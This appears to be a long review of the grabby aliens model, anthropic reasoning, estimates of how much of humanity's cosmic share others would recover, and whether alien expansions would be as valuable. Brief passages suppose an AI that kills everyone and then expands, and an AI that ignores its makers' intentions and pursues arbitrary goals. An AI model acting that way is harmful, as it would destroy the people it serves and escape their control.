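If long-lived planets are not habitable, there is little earliness left to explain. Planets that orbit close enough to a small star to stay warm may keep one side permanently facing it, suffer violent flares, get too little ultraviolet light early on, or lose their air. Hanson and colleagues reply that these problems would have to rule out small stars almost completely to explain why we seem early. They tried making a star's suitability proportional to the cube of its mass, so that a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass counts for a thousandth as much. With more than 1.5 hard steps, we still looked very early whenever planets could last a trillion years. They add that life may take many paths. For example, many planets seem to be covered by oceans, where most of these problems matter less.

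The fact that we orbit the Sun rather than a smaller star is evidence for the critics. A deadline cancels the advantage small stars would have had in the distant future, but small stars also outnumber stars like the Sun today. If their planets were just as suitable, about 19 in 20 civilisations born around now should orbit a star that lasts longer than the Sun.

Our star is also young, having formed 9.2 billion years after the Big Bang. Hanson and colleagues calculate that if planets can stay habitable for more than about 20 billion years and $n$ is above about 4, fewer than a tenth of the stars that have produced civilisations by now should have formed so late. They take this as a sign that $n$ is fairly low or that life began elsewhere before reaching Earth. Another possible explanation is that planets rarely stay habitable for that long, which would shrink the puzzle the model was built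 to solve.

### Is our date a fair sample?

Hanson and colleagues can use our date to estimate the birth rate of grabby civilisations even if we never expand. They compare us to someone on a strange planet who can estimate its gravity from how high she could jump, without jumping. But our date is a good sample only if the step from our stage to expansion is quick, as they assume. If we still face a hard step that usually takes billions of years, grabby civilisations tend to begin later in a planet's history than we have reached, and the estimated birth rate is wrong.

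Friederich and Wenmackers (2023), in *The future of intelligence in the Universe*, object to any use of the date as evidence for a deadline. They compare the reasoning to the *Doomsday argument*, which says that humanity will probably die out soon because, if trillions of people were still to come, we would be strangely early among all humans. Both arguments depend on how surprising our position would be to someone who knew the physics and the history of the stars but not their own date. Nobody has ever been in that state, so it is hard to say how likely such a person should think a grabby future is before learning the date.

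Friederich and Wenmackers suspect that the model's assumptions are not very likely to hold. Civilisations must be fast, long-lasting and visible, must prevent others from arising, and must appear according to the power law. If these five conditions were independent and each had a 50 percent chance, all five would hold with a probability of 3 percent. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely with a deadline than without one would raise that to 76 percent. If each condition had only a 10 percent chance, the same evidence would raise the probability of all five to just 0.1 percent. Some of the obstacles Friederich and Wenmackers mention are less damaging to the model than they look because, as they acknowledge, a difficulty that a few civilisations overcome just adds another step to it.

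The argument from earliness also depends on a rule for reasoning about observers. A deadline removes late civilisations but creates no early ones, so the SIA gives it no credit for our date. The argument needs something like the *self-sampling assumption* (SSA), the rule that we should reason as if drawn at random from the actual observers in some class. (Tristan Cook later extended the model to cover both rules.)

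Kipping offers people who accept the SIA another route to a partly full universe, without hard steps or long-lived stars. Let $X$ be the number of expansions that we would expect to have reached a given galaxy by now. The share of galaxies already taken is then $1-e^{-X}$. If civilisations like ours become more common in proportion to expansions, the number of observers in empty galaxies is proportional to

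$$X e^{-X}$$

This is largest at $X=1$, when 63 percent of the universe is full, because there are few civilisations when there are few expansions, and many expansions leave little room for civilisations.

However, the peak is broad. If we start by giving equal weight to every power of ten for the rate of expansions, every filled share between 0 and 100 percent ends up equally likely. The SIA therefore counts strongly against a nearly untouched universe, but it barely favours 63 percent over 30.

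Removing the hard steps also increases the estimated distance between expanders. In Kipping's model, expanders appear at a steady rate from 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, so the earliest have had over 9 billion years to spread. If they travel at almost the speed of light, one start per billion galaxies would fill half the universe. Hanson's figure is about one per million, because the civilisations in his model mostly appear late and have had little time to grow. If evolution had few hard steps, we could therefore be first in a much larger region than he estimates.

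### Expanders that nobody would notice

Hanson and colleagues rely on the empty sky to estimate how fast civilisations expand, but expansion might be hard to see. Ivliev accepts much of their model but rejects the assumption that expansion would be visible. In his view, the model limits how densely advanced civilisations can be packed but gives little information about how visible they are. Friederich and Wenmackers add that a civilisation hoping to keep expanding after it meets others might prefer to coexist with them. It might then avoid rebuilding every star, because doing so could spoil shared territory, look hostile, or reveal its position. Its probes could take fuel from planets instead.

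Hanson and colleagues allow for a mild version of this. If grabby civilisations change their territory only subtly, they may spread more slowly than half the speed of light. Astronomers could then look for the edges of their territories, which would appear as long circular arcs across the sky. The rest of the model still works, as long as we would notice being inside such a territory.

Quiet expanders that let newcomers arise are a bigger problem for the model, because they set no deadline. They could hold most of the universe while civilisations kept appearing for trillions of years, and our early arrival would be as puzzling as before. But their restraint would have to last, because a single civilisation that claimed everything within its reach could restore the deadline.

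### Why are we not grabby ourselves?

*The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox* (Barta 2023) argues that the model's own reasoning counts against it. Hanson and colleagues find our date surprising because most observers should live later, around small stars. They explain it by proposing that grabby civilisations fill the universe before those observers can appear. But grabby civilisations would presumably have far more members than all the isolated planets put together. If we are a random sample of observers, we should therefore expect to belong to a grabby civilisation, which we do not.

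Counting the members of grabby civilisations could easily outweigh the original argument for a deadline. Suppose that a deadline makes our date fifty times less surprising, but that a trillion members of grabby civilisations will eventually live for every person on a planet like ours. If we treated ourselves as a random sample from everyone, the deadline would be twenty billion times less likely on balance.

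The computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes in *Once we can see them, it's too late* that Hanson leaves this question open, accepting without explanation that our experience is human-like and trying to explain everything else from there. In practice, Hanson samples only from civilisations that arose on their own planets. Barta finds this arbitrary. If we may exclude members of grabby civilisations because we know we are not among them, we may also exclude everyone around small stars for the same reason, and then the date when we appeared needs no explanation.

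Hanson's choice is more defensible than that suggests, because his model is about when civilisations begin, and members of an existing civilisation do not begin a new one. But it is still a choice, and the evidence for a deadline depends on it. The estimates of distance and meeting time are safer, because anyone who already believes in grabby civilisations can use the date we appeared to estimate how common they are.

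Barta also considers ways to keep the deadline without the extra observers. Expansion might destroy everything it reaches. Hanson and colleagues mention one such case, in which a civilisation sets off a vacuum collapse that spreads at the speed of light. In *Beware Cosmic Errors*, Hanson also says he may have missed frequent disasters that sweep the whole cosmos, though every disaster we know of has a limited reach. Alternatively, grabby civilisations might expand with robots and leave their territory almost uninhabited, which Barta finds hard to reconcile with their urge to expand.

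Barta's remaining option is that grabby civilisations have no inner experience and therefore do not count as observers. He thinks this needs an extraordinary explanation, and one he offers is that they are unconscious artificial intelligences. Lack of experience is a less strange assumption for self-copying machines than for animals that learned to build spaceships, because nobody yet knows whether a machine has to feel anything to settle a galaxy.

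## If we never expanded, how much of our share would others take?

Arriving first matters less if somebody else would have arrived soon afterwards. Suppose travellers from Earth would be first to 90 percent of the galaxies within their reach, but others would reach all of those galaxies within the next billion years. Now suppose our neighbours have such a head start that we would be first to only 5 percent, but the expansion of space prevents them from ever reaching those. If humanity died out tomorrow, others would still settle the galaxies in the first case, though later, while those in the second would stay empty forever. Counting only who arrives first therefore overstates how much depends on us in the first case.

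The *recovered share* is the fraction of the resources we would get by expanding from Earth that other civilisations would take if we never expanded. If others would settle four-fifths of the galaxies we would have settled, the recovered share is 80 percent, and the remaining fifth would stay empty. This assumes that nothing expands from Earth, since an AI that killed everyone and then spread would take the galaxies itself. The recovered share also doesn't measure how well others would use the resources.

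We do not know which universe we live in, so we have to average over the possibilities. If $S_i$ is the share of the reachable universe that we would get in universe $i$, and $r_i$ is the fraction of it that others would recover, the overall recovered share is

$$R=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,S_i\,r_i}{\sum_i w_i\,S_i}$$

where $w_i$ is the weight we give to that universe. Researchers disagree mainly about the weights.

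### How many civilisations see what we see?

Suppose two theories seem equally likely before we consider our own existence. On the sparse theory, only one civilisation ever reaches our stage, and it sees an empty sky. On the crowded theory, 10,000 do. Of these, 100 see an empty sky and 9,900 can see another civilisation expanding.

If all civilisations are the same size, the crowded theory implies 100 times as many observers in our situation as the sparse one. The SIA therefore makes the crowded theory 100 times as likely, which gives it a probability of about 99 percent.

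Under the SSA, the answer depends on which class of actual observers we count ourselves as a random member of. If the class contains every civilisation at our stage, a random member is certain to see an empty sky if the sparse theory is true, and has a 1 percent chance of seeing one if the crowded theory is true. The odds are then 100 to 1 in favour of the sparse theory. If the class contains only civilisations that see an empty sky, our observation isn't evidence for either theory, and the odds stay even. We can therefore start from the same facts and give the crowded theory a probability of 99, 50 or 1 percent.

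The SIA favours universes with many civilisations only if enough of them are in our position. Olson and Ord show that the total number of observers cancels out. In this example, the crowded theory has 10,000 times as many civilisations, so the SIA initially favours it by 10,000 to 1. But only one in a hundred of those civilisations sees an empty sky, which reduces the odds to 100 to 1.

Supporters of the SSA can argue that in a large enough universe, a civilisation like ours would exist somewhere no matter how rare life was, so our existence is no evidence that life is common. Supporters of the SIA can reply that we know life arose on this particular planet, which is more likely if life arises often.

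The SIA can also seem to settle scientific questions too easily. Philosophers call someone who uses it that way a "presumptuous philosopher". *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* applies the reasoning to panspermia, the idea that life can travel from one star to another. If life can do this, there may be a billion times as many civilisations, so under the SIA we should be almost certain that it can. Critics would say we should find out by studying microbes and meteorites.

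### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

Katja Grace argued in *SIA doomsday* (2010) that the SIA places much of the Great Filter in our future. Suppose that one planet in a trillion produces an expanding civilisation. The filter could be early, so that one planet in a trillion reaches our stage and all of those civilisations expand, or late, so that one in a million reaches our stage and only one in a million of those expands. The sky would look equally empty in both cases, but a late filter leaves a million times as many civilisations at our stage. The SIA therefore favours the late filter by a million to one, which makes our own chance of expanding look very poor.

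Grace's thesis, whose abstract appears in *Katja Grace waxes Meteuphoric* (2015), also compares three rules for reasoning about observers. All three imply that human extinction is more likely than we would otherwise think, although one of them, the self-sampling assumption (SSA), gives different results for some values of the model's parameters.

*SIA won't doom you*, an early reply, objects that every argument about the filter depends on time, and that we know roughly how old the galaxy is. For example, if civilisations everywhere had only just begun to appear, the sky would be empty even without a filter.

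The model behind Olson and Ord's $1/q$ correction takes the date into account and still supports Grace. With $q$ and $v$ again standing for the fraction of civilisations that expand and their speed, let $\gamma$ be the rate at which civilisations reach our stage. Let $s$ measure how much space and time an expansion at the speed of light could have started in and still reached us by now. The number of civilisations that find themselves in empty space is then proportional to $\gamma e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}$. If every power of ten for $\gamma$ is equally plausible, adding up all the possibilities gives

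$$\int_0^\infty \gamma\,e^{-\gamma q v^3 s}\,\frac{d\gamma}{\gamma}=\frac{1}{q\,v^3 s}$$

The date affects only $s$, which is the same for every value of $q$, so $s$ cancels when we compare values of $q$. The weight on each value is still proportional to $1/q$.

*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* objects that expanding civilisations might run so many computer simulations of their own past that most observers in our situation live inside one. A late filter would leave fewer civilisations to run these simulations. If each expanding civilisation ran the same number of simulations, the number of simulated observers would be proportional to $q$, which would cancel the factor of $1/q$.

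Even if Grace is right, her argument has little effect on the recovered share. The empty sky limits how common expanding civilisations can be, whether few planets reach our stage or few civilisations get past it. A late filter makes us less likely to expand, but if we did, we would have about as many competitors as with an early filter. The exception is a filter so strict that almost nobody ever expands, which would leave hardly any expansion for us to influence.

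### Finnveden's estimate

Lukas Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019) estimates how common those competitors are. He illustrates the method with the roughly $10^{22}$ stars in the observable universe. If civilisations arose once per $10^{10}$ stars, there would be a trillion of them, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us. If they arose once per $10^{20}$ stars, there would be about a hundred, and it would not be surprising if none had arrived. If they arose once per $10^{30}$ stars, we would probably be alone, but a very large region of space would also contain ten billion times fewer civilisations like ours than in the second case. The SIA therefore makes us nearly certain that civilisations are not that rare, unless we were already extremely confident that they are.

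The full calculation uses $f$, the chance that an Earth-like planet ever produces a civilisation that travels between galaxies. Finnveden assumes that craft move at 80 percent of the speed of light and regain their speed every 300 million years. On these assumptions, about $N = 1.74\times 10^{16}$ planets could have sent somebody to our galaxy by now. The chance that none did is roughly $e^{-fN}$, and the SIA multiplies each value of $f$ by the number of civilisations like ours, which makes the weight proportional to

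$$f\,e^{-fN}$$

This is largest at $f=1/N$, or about one planet in 17 quadrillion. In Olson and Ord's model, the expression for civilisations in empty space has the same form.

Finnveden's starting guess hardly affects his result, because the curve is narrow on a scale of powers of ten. He deliberately began with a pessimistic guess, that life arises on about one planet in $10^{100}$. When he instead assumed one origin per planet, his median for $f$ rose only from $3.9\times 10^{-17}$ to $4.0\times 10^{-17}$.

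He then simulated the spread of civilisations through a sphere with a radius of 40 billion light years, from the Big Bang until the universe is about 60 billion years old. To keep the calculation manageable, he used 100,000 random points to represent about 400 billion galaxies. The first civilisation to reach a point kept it.

On average, travellers from Earth get 5 percent of the space within their reach, because others have already taken the rest. If we never set out, others would eventually take 64 percent of our portion, and 36 percent would stay empty. (Finnveden's summary rounds these to 70 and 30 percent.) The permanent loss would be 1.8 percent of the space within reach, or about 180 million galaxies at the density Ord uses.

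At the median value of $f$, we would get only 0.5 percent of the space within reach, and others would take nearly all of that share if we never expanded. Our average share is 5 percent because we would hold much more in a minority of emptier universes, where others would also take much less of our share. A commenter on the essay accepted the rough size of the estimate for how common civilisations are, but noted that most of the value at stake might still lie in universes where we hardly overlap with anyone.

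The recovered share changes moderately when Finnveden varies his assumptions:

| Assumption | Recovered share |
|---|---|
| Main version | 64% |
| Craft never regain the speed they lose | 51% |
| Craft move at half the speed of light, and we would see others coming | 56% |
| Civilisations appear 2 to 4.55 billion years after their planet forms | 60% |
| Civilisations appear 4.55 to 8 billion years after their planet forms | 73% |
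| Habitable planets form early, and civilisations appear quickly | 49% |
| Habitable planets form late, and civilisations appear slowly | 81% |

Late planets make the recovered share higher because more competitors are still to come. They also get extra weight because they let more civilisations arise at about the same time as ours and hold more space. Finnveden estimates that this makes the last row count about 7.5 times as much as the main version, before considering how well each fits the astronomical evidence. In reply to the sceptical comment, he said he had little confidence in the exact distribution of $f$ but expected the recovered share to be between 30 and 95 percent. His main doubts were whether travel between galaxies is possible and whether something made civilisations suddenly much more common in recent cosmic history.

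### Cook's simulations

Tristan Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, treats more of these assumptions as unknown. Cook starts with probabilities for eight quantities, five of which matter most. He allows up to 20 hard steps but considers low numbers more likely. Each step can take anywhere from a billion to $10^{29}$ years on average, with every power of ten equally probable. The maximum time that planets can stay habitable ranges from 5 billion to 20 trillion years, with shorter limits more likely. He also assumes that at least 1 percent of civilisations become grabby and that their median expansion speed is half that of light.

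Cook ran the calculation with three starting guesses about the number of hard steps. The balanced guess gives about even odds that fewer than one civilisation arises, on average, in a volume the size of the observable universe. He then updated on three facts: when we appeared, how long Earth has been and will remain habitable, and that we see no grabby civilisations. The table shows the resulting probability that we are alone in the observable universe.

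| Rule | Few hard steps | Balanced | Many hard steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, drawing from civilisations that are not grabby | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| SSA, drawing from all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| Counting our copies' choices, to maximise total welfare | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Counting our copies' choices, to maximise average welfare | 70% | 89% | 94% |

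The figures for the two rules about copies show how much weight someone should give, in making decisions, to the possibility that we are alone. They are not probabilities.

Under the SSA, the result depends heavily on whether small, long-lived stars can support advanced life. If they cannot, civilisations like ours are typical even without a deadline. Cook also ran a version that gave roughly equal starting weight to all values in each quantity's range and set the limit on how long planets stay habitable to at least 30 billion years. In that version, the probability of being alone fell to 59 percent. It fell to 40 percent when he assumed only that we are not inside a grabby civilisation, rather than that none is visible.

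Cook could not reproduce the conclusion of Hanson and colleagues that grabby civilisations explain our early date, partly because, he argues, they change the class of observers halfway through. They estimate the number of hard steps by comparing us with civilisations on planets that last about as long as Earth, but judge how early we are by comparing us with civilisations on planets of every lifespan. If they had used only planets with lifespans like Earth's, we would not look particularly early, because star formation is declining. If they had included all planets throughout, our date would favour either few hard steps or short-lived planets, and both make us look less early.

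Two of Cook's simulated universes show how the share that others would take in our place can vary, even when others exist. In the universe that best fits our observations, about 7,000 grabby civilisations arise in a volume the size of the observable universe, and an expansion from Earth gets only about 0.1 percent of our future light cone. In another, where someone trying to maximise total welfare would have much more influence, about 150 arise in the same volume, widely spaced, and ours gets 31 percent. This second universe has fewer civilisations like ours, but each has much more to lose.

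### Why causal and evidential reasoners disagree

In 2025, Maxime Riché used both studies to estimate the recovered share under different theories of how to make decisions. *Causal decision theory* counts only what an act causes, while *evidential decision theory* counts everything the act is evidence for, including the choices of similar agents.

The most similar agents would be exact copies of us. If the universe is large enough, the same arrangement of atoms should occur more than once, and Cook cites Tegmark's estimate that the nearest exact copy of you is about $10^{10^{29}}$ metres away. You can't affect your copy, but you both face the same choice with the same brain, so your copy will make the same decision as you.

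If our choices count as evidence about exact copies of us, Riché cautiously estimates that others would recover 64 percent of our share, a figure he takes directly from Finnveden. His best guess is 84 percent, which he got by measuring areas on one of Cook's graphs. If only causal effects count, he concludes that others would mostly not replace us, recovering less than 1 percent of our share on Finnveden's starting assumptions and less than 50 percent on Cook's.

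An invented example shows why the answers differ so much. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that we are alone and would get the entire reachable universe. There is a 70 percent chance that the universe is crowded, in which case we would hold 5 percent and others would recover 90 percent of that if we stayed at home. The expected loss from never expanding, as a fraction of the reachable universe, is

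$$0.3\times 1 \;+\; 0.7\times 0.05\times 0.1 \;=\; 0.3+0.0035$$

If we never expanded, others would take only 9 percent of our share overall ($0.0315/0.335$). Almost 99 percent of the expected loss comes from the possibility that the universe is empty, even though it is probably crowded. A causal reasoner therefore acts almost as if we were certain to be alone.

Now suppose that the crowded universe contains more copies of us, because more planets there produce civilisations. An evidential reasoner counts what happens to all of them:

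| Copies in the crowded universe for each copy in the empty one | Recovered share | Part of the expected loss in the empty universe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 99% |
| 10 | 48% | 90% |
| 100 | 83% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 8% |

The recovered share cannot rise above 90 percent here, because that is its value in the crowded universe. With 100 copies, others recover most of what we would have held, but nearly half the loss still comes from the empty universe. The total expected loss also more than doubles, from 0.30 to 0.65, because the choice now decides what happens in many more places. A high recovered share means that a smaller fraction of what the copies would hold depends on whether they expand, but an evidential reasoner can still have a lot at stake.

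In more realistic models, the amount each copy would hold falls as copies become more common. Once there is more than about one expanding civilisation per reachable universe, ten times as many copies would each hold about a tenth as much. Universes with only a few expanders therefore still have substantial weight in Riché's estimates, which is why the estimates are not closer to 100 percent. If he ignores how much each copy would hold and just counts copies, his best guess rises from 84 to 90 percent.

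The recovered share depends on whether someone accepts the SIA as well as on whether they reason causally or evidentially, so describing the dispute as causal against evidential is slightly misleading. The SIA makes universes more probable in proportion to the number of our copies they contain. A causal reasoner who accepts it therefore gives more weight to crowded universes, and would arrive at the same recovered share as an evidential reasoner who doesn't adjust the probabilities. Riché's low figures apply only to someone who rejects both the SIA and the idea that our copies' choices count. Someone who accepts both would count the copies twice.

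Finnveden prefers *anthropic decision theory*, which Stuart Armstrong proposed as a way to count the copies only once. It keeps the original probabilities but treats each choice as one that all our copies make together. For someone who wants the greatest total good, it usually recommends the same acts as the SIA. A comment on Finnveden's essay describes an exception. Suppose one theory implies that Earth was certain to have inhabitants but that only planets almost exactly like it do, while another gives every planet a 50 percent chance of having them. Under the SIA, the first theory gets twice the weight of the second, because it makes our own existence twice as likely. But someone who also cares about the choices of similar reasoners on other kinds of planets would give much more weight to the second theory, which implies more inhabitants.

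### What could change the answer

Riché argues that even someone unsure which decision theory is correct should mostly follow evidential decision theory, because it counts the effects of many more choices. He acknowledges that this step is not fully rigorous. It assumes that we can compare stakes across the two theories, and the same reasoning would favor almost any theory that implies there are enough copies of the decision-maker.

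The number of copies is also hard to define. In an infinite universe, both common and rare civilisations would have infinitely many copies, so it's unclear what it would mean for one to have more. Finnveden and Cook avoid this problem by considering a very large but finite region. In a finite universe where particles can vary continuously, there might be no exact copies, and the argument would have to rely on civilisations merely similar to ours. Riché expects the recovered share to be even higher if we are correlated with these similar civilisations, because many of them arise in crowded universes.

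The copies matter less to someone who wants to raise average welfare rather than total welfare. That person has more influence over the average where there are few others, which is why Cook's figures for average and total welfare are so different. But if grabby civilisations could trade on very favourable terms, someone concerned with average welfare should act as if others exist, because trade would let us influence how they use their resources. If these civilisations were likely to fight and destroy much of what they held, even someone concerned with total welfare might do better to plan for a universe without them.

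The causal estimate depends heavily on how common we assume expanding civilisations are. In the example, lowering the chance of a crowded universe from 70 to 10 percent reduces the causal reasoner's recovered share from 9 to 0.5 percent. With 1,000 copies, the same change reduces the recovered share only from 89 to 76 percent.

Riché adds that greater uncertainty usually raises the evidential estimate, because a wider range of beliefs gives more probability to crowded universes, and counting our copies there increases their weight further. The estimate rises only if the range includes universes with at least about one expanding civilisation per reachable universe. If biologists showed that life is far rarer than that, most of the recovery would disappear for evidential reasoners as well.

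Others would usually arrive later than we would, and stars would burn fuel in the meantime. Riché guesses the delay could be anything from zero to 40 billion years or more. Many stars like the Sun would burn out during the longer delays, though the smallest stars would not. Allowing for this, he lowers his best guess of how much of our share others would take from 84 to 79 percent.

That reduction may be too small. It partly assumes a 50 percent chance that a future civilisation would get most of its energy from dark energy, dark matter or loose gas, which decay slowly or hardly at all. Nobody knows how to use dark energy or dark matter as fuel. If half of what we could have used were gone by the time others arrived, the recovered share would be 42 percent instead of 84. But some of the stars that would burn out before others arrived would also have burned out before we arrived, so those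 should not count as losses.

**A later species on Earth.** If humanity died out but other animals survived, a species descended from them might build spacecraft in the billion years or so that Earth remains habitable. Even a billion-year delay would put only about a fifth of the galaxies out of reach, so that species could still take most of our share, even if the universe held no other civilizations.

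The possibility that a later species would expand matters most to a causal reasoner, because nearly all of that reasoner's expected loss comes from the case where the universe is empty. If a later species had a one in five chance of expanding half a billion years from now, the causal reasoner's recovered share in the example would rise from 9 percent to about 25 percent.

One chance in five may be far too high. If going from animals to a technological civilisation was a hard step that usually takes 100 billion years, the chance of a repeat within a billion years is only about 1 percent. The chance also depends on what survives. If a pandemic killed only humans, evolution could start again from apes, crows and octopuses, but if a disaster left only microbes, evolution would have to repeat in one billion years what took more than three billion the first time.

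## Does it matter whose expansion fills the space?

If others would settle most of the galaxies we left empty, the cost of our absence depends on how well they would use them. Suppose that an expansion from Earth would create value $V$ with each unit of resources it held, that other civilisations would create $W$ with each unit, and that they would recover a share $r$ of what we would have held. If we never expand, the loss per unit is

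$$V-rW$$

An expansion with more suffering than happiness could be worse than empty space, so $V$ and $W$ can both be negative. The table uses Riché's best guess of 0.84 for evidential reasoners, and 0.01 as an example of the low values he gives for causal reasoners.

| Our expansion ($V$) | Others' expansion ($W$) | Loss if $r=0.84$ | Loss if $r=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
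| 1 | −1 | 1.84 | 1.01 |
| −0.5 | −1 | 0.34 | −0.49 |
| −1 | −1 | −0.16 | −0.99 |

A negative loss is a gain. With the higher recovered share, the loss from our absence is only 16 percent of $V$ if others would do as well as we would, and zero if they would do 19 percent better. With the lower share, the loss hardly depends on how well others would do. In the fourth row, someone who expects an expansion from Earth to do harm might still want it to happen, because it would keep out someone worse.

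### If aliens count, does extinction matter less?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok argues that the existence of aliens should make people worry much less about human extinction if they care about all minds, including those of animals and aliens, and care about the distant future as much as the present.

Tabarrok starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Parfit held that the step from 99 percent to everyone is worse than the step from peace to 99 percent, because only extinction removes all future generations. Tabarrok replies that if aliens would fill the same space with equally valuable lives, the distant future is much the same in all three cases. The cases then differ mainly in how many people are killed now, and by that measure the step from peace to 99 percent is by far the worse one.

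Tabarrok thinks we could reach this conclusion without finding a civilisation. Finding microbes on a nearby planet would raise our estimate of how common intelligent life is, and Hanson's model gives a reason to expect other civilisations even without any discovery. Tabarrok concludes that we should be more willing to gamble on technologies such as AI and biotechnology, which might bring either disaster or enormous benefits. Climate change, which could do great damage but probably would not kill everyone, would become a relatively greater concern.

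Readers of his essay raised several objections, including that even a small share of space left unfilled by others would be huge compared with anything on Earth today. In Finnveden's simulation, about 180 million galaxies would stay empty without us. For someone who counts future people equally, that loss is far worse than the deaths of 99 percent of the people now alive. Tabarrok's reversal of Parfit's ranking therefore works only if others would fill virtually all the space we would have filled.

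His argument is stronger as a comparison between ways of helping the distant future. Another reader pointed out that people who don't work on preventing extinction could work on something else, such as preventing futures full of suffering. If replacement makes extinction one-sixth as bad, that could easily change which project should come first.

Others doubted that aliens would create anything we value. Tabarrok's defenders answered that if ethics resembles mathematics, aliens are as likely to discover it as we are. But even a modest doubt matters. If there is an 80 percent chance that aliens would do as well as we would, and a 20 percent chance that they would create nothing of value because good values are peculiar to humans, then $W$ is $0.8V$. With $r$ at 0.84, the loss from extinction roughly doubles, from 16 to 33 percent of $V$.

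Humanity may also be irreplaceable in some ways. Fanciullo, in *Why prevent human extinction?*, describes several theorists who hold that humanity's existence has value beyond the welfare of the people in it. On such a view, a galaxy of happy aliens would not make up for our disappearance, just as thriving English literature would not make up for the loss of Bengali literature. And extinction would kill more than eight billion people, which is a strong reason to prevent it whatever happens in other galaxies.

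### Are we a typical civilisation?

Tabarrok assumes without argument that an expansion from Earth would produce about as much value from the same resources as other expansions would. Riché defends this claim, which he calls the similarity hypothesis. He speculates that other expansions would produce 95 to 99 percent as much value, but uses 90 percent in his calculations to be cautious.

His main reason is that we should assume we are typical until we learn otherwise, and little we could learn would change the estimate much. Suppose we found out that humans are unusually compassionate, and that this would double the value of our expansion if it still influenced our descendants after a million years. If the chance of such a lasting influence is 5 percent, we should expect our expansion to be only 5 percent more valuable than a typical one.

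Riché also argues that the civilisations that matter most have won a series of competitions. The chemistry that produces intelligent life fastest will lead to most of the expansions, and it is probably based on carbon and water. On each planet, one species comes to dominate, then perhaps the regions with the best farmland and trade routes, the states with the strongest economies, and the companies that build the most capable AI. In the end, between ten and ten thousand people might have real influence over the expansion. Evolution and economics could push these civilisations further towards a common pattern, since any species that trades and works in large groups has uses for reputation, fairness and punishment.

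*Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, the introduction to Riché's series, lists other people's arguments on both sides without endorsing them. One is that humans may be more compassionate than most intelligent species, since we are unusually compassionate among animals on Earth. Another is that we know we are conscious, which makes it more likely that our successors would be conscious too. On the other side, conscious successors can suffer, and humans are probably biased in favour of themselves.

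The argument from typicality does not show that $V$ and $W$ are equal if we judge them by human values. If a thousand civilisations each wanted to fill the universe with their own favourite kind of life, all of them could be typical, yet each would judge the other 999 expansions to be worth less than its own. The argument is more plausible for someone who cares only about welfare, because aliens who enjoy their strange lives would then count as much as humans who enjoy theirs. The races also show at most that expanding civilisations start out alike, and two similar groups of engineers could still build AIs with very different goals. Riché says that he has not reviewed the arguments against his case.

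One reader objected that we can influence what our descendants do but not what aliens do. Riché answered that his hypothesis is about how good each expansion would be on average, not how much anyone can improve it. Both points can be right. Suppose each expansion is worth 1 per unit of resources, and reformers on Earth could raise ours to 1.5. With $r$ at 0.84, the loss from our absence would rise from 0.16 to 0.66. But the aliens presumably have reformers too, and a fair estimate of $W$ already includes what they will achieve. Our influence is a good reason to work on improving our expansion, but it is a reason to think ours will be better than average only if we expect to use it better than others use theirs.

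### What would expanding civilisations value?

Perhaps all sufficiently intelligent beings eventually discover the same moral truths, in which case $W$ would be close to $V$ no matter who expanded. Brian Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, doubts that such truths exist. He adds that even if they did, a superintelligence might not care about them, just as many brilliant people know how much farm animals suffer and eat meat anyway.

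Competition could also override whatever a civilisation learned about ethics. Buhler (2023), in *The Grabby Values Selection Thesis*, argues that some values encourage expansion more than others, so the civilisations with the most territory will tend to hold values that encourage it. Hanson similarly suggested in 1998 that colonists far from the origin of an expansion would "primarily value whatever it takes to stay at the leading edge".

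Concern about suffering is likely to be lost in a competition to expand. In *Why we may expect our successors not to care about suffering*, Buhler argues that people who want to prevent suffering have to give up some opportunities to expand, while rivals who don't care can take them all.

Buhler expects this selection to be much stronger within a civilisation than between civilisations, and a simple example shows why it could be. Suppose that two groups on the same planet can both travel at almost the speed of light, but one first spends a million years working out how to expand without causing suffering. The other group will reach every galaxy a million years earlier, leaving almost nothing for the cautious group. If the cautious group instead started on its own planet, a billion light years from its rival, the same delay would move the border between them by half a million light years,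 which is only 0.1% of the half a billion that each would otherwise have held.

Buhler also gives the best counter-argument, which he credits to Carl Shulman. People with nearly any goal have a reason to settle territory first and decide what to do with it later. Shulman argued in 2012 that people who want the greatest number of rich, happy lives would expand almost as eagerly as those who want only expansion. Selection also needs many rivals and a long time. If an early AI or government permanently fixed a civilisation's values, competition inside it would be unlikely to change them. One reader of the essay added that the people now trying to control advanced AI seem keener on power than average, though not drastically.

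Schmidhuber predicts that AIs will compete for resources. Asked which values are good, he says in *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI* that "the survivors will define this in hindsight". He may well be right about what the survivors will call good, but that gives us no reason to agree with them. If surviving made values good, every successful expansion would be good by definition, and it would not matter whose it was.

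Values might also depend on accidents of history. Evolution probably gives many intelligent species some taste for learning, play and cooperation, but much else could vary, including whether they care about strangers or other species. AI adds another source of chance, since, as one reader of Buhler's essay noted, an AI that did not follow its makers' intentions could have almost any goal, which would undo much of what evolution and culture had selected. An alien species much like us could therefore start an expansion that neither it nor we would have wanted, and humans could do the same.

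Selection would bring $V$ and $W$ closer together, perhaps at a low level, while accidents would spread the outcomes out. Nobody knows which effect will be stronger, so an estimate as precise as 95 to 99 percent is hard to defend, even as an average.

### Could expansion do more harm than good?

Tomasik estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that, if humans or their successors colonise space, they will cause more suffering than they prevent. He assumes that recognisably human values stay in control. The estimate excludes happiness, so it is not a probability that the future would be bad overall.

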